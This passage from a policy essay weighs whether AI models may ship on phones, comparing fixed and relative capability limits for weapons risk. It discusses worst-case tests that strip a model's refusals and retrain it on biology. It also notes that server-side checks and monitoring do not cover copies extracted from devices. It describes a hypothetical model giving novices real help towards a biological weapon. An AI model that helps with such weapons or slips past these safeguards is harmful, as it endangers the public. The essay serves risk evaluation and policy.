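Today's browser model, at about 4 GB, very probably passes all three tests. The worst-case result is the least certain, but gpt-oss-120b, which has about 30 times as many parameters as the larger Chrome model, stayed below High after expensive retraining. Small models have since improved, though Meta still rated Muse Glimmer, which has about 30 billion parameters, as moderate or lower.

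If the browser model is below every capability threshold, the security test imposes no requirements on it, so it doesn't matter that Chrome's copy fails to meet even level 1. The model passes the safeguard test because the argument for shipping it depends on its limited capabilities. Google could confirm the worst-case result with little effort by retraining the model for biology and hacking and publishing the scores.

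In the second case, which is hypothetical, a company a few years from now has a phone model that behaves well and refuses every dangerous request. After the company's testers remove the refusals and train the model on biology, it gives novices real help towards making a known biological weapon. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open models may reach the High capability level if progress continues at a similar pace.

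This model fails all three tests. It has reached OpenAI's High threshold and probably the corresponding thresholds at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those two companies ask for more protection than a phone can provide. If the model ran on a server, its developer might keep the risk acceptable by checking users and monitoring requests, but neither safeguard would cover a copy extracted from a phone. The model's good behaviour in the product doesn't change the result.

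The company could still host the model and put a weaker one on the phone, or train a new version without the dangerous material and test that. Removing only part of the material may not be enough. OpenAI cut some biology material in gpt-oss's training data by about half, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable model without the cut. The company would have to repeat the whole worst-case test on the new version, including with hazardous documents supplied by the tester, because filtering the training data doesn't stop a model from using documents it is given.

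A model just below High is harder to judge. The company can't take back extracted copies, and its testers may have missed something that a later attacker will find. For both reasons, the limit for local deployment should be somewhat below High, as Tse and colleagues recommend for open weights. Google's tracked level for weapons might be a practical starting point, because it already covers models that could contribute to smaller attacks.

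### When an equally dangerous open model already exists

Suppose the phone model in the second case is ready to ship, but an open-weight model with the same dangerous ability has been available for six months. The company would still hold its model back under a fixed limit, but could release it under a relative one because the model adds little to what people can already get.

Those who favour a relative limit can argue that withholding the on-device model would protect nobody, because a novice who wants help with a weapon can already download the open model. Hundreds of millions of people would go without a better assistant that works offline and keeps their messages and medical questions on their own phones. People with poor internet connections or good reasons not to trust a server would lose the most.

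The best reply is that the company probably can't show the two models are equally dangerous. *Beyond the Binary* contrasts Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic flagged for potentially high weapons risk, with DeepSeek's openly published R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks. But general benchmarks don't measure how much a model helps with weapons, and the paper acknowledges that they may not match Anthropic's measures.

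Small differences in risk also matter when the harm is enormous. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack would kill a million people. If shipping the phone model raises the yearly chance of an attack by 1 in 100,000, the expected toll is 10 extra deaths a year, which a society might accept for a product that so many people use. If it raises the chance by 1 in 1,000, the expected toll is 1,000 extra deaths a year. No benchmark or trial with volunteers could reliably tell these two cases apart.

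A fixed limit avoids that problem, because the company only has to find out what its own model can do. It also prevents a series of small capability increases from adding up past the limit. Wallace and colleagues, who themselves relied partly on a relative comparison, warn that successive open releases could reach High or Critical capability without any one release being much more capable than the last.

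A fixed limit also lets hosting sites and cloud companies try to keep the open model away from many novices. Installing an equivalent model on every new phone would undo much of that effort.

The best objection to a fixed limit is that it can become stricter than necessary as defences improve. If companies that make DNA to order had to screen every order for dangerous sequences, the same model might do much less harm, and an old limit would keep a useful product off phones for little gain. Tse and colleagues allow for this by making the threshold depend on how resilient society is. A good fixed limit could do the same if it were revised in response to evidence of better defences, and not merely because a competitor had released something dangerous.

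Keeping a model off devices also does less harm to users than withholding open weights does to researchers. Some research can't be done through a server, so researchers who can't download a model can't do it. Phone users could still reach the hosted version and keep a weaker model for offline use, so they would mainly lose privacy and offline access on the hardest tasks. If an equally good open model is available, the people who care most about privacy and offline access could install it on a suitable computer. Most people never would, so they would still lose both on those tasks.

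For weapons that could kill very many people, a fixed limit on models shipped on devices therefore seems better, even when an equally dangerous open model is already public. A relative limit is still reasonable for fraud and most everyday hacking. If only one company follows the fixed limit, it may lose customers to a company that doesn't, so regulators would probably have to set the limit for everyone.
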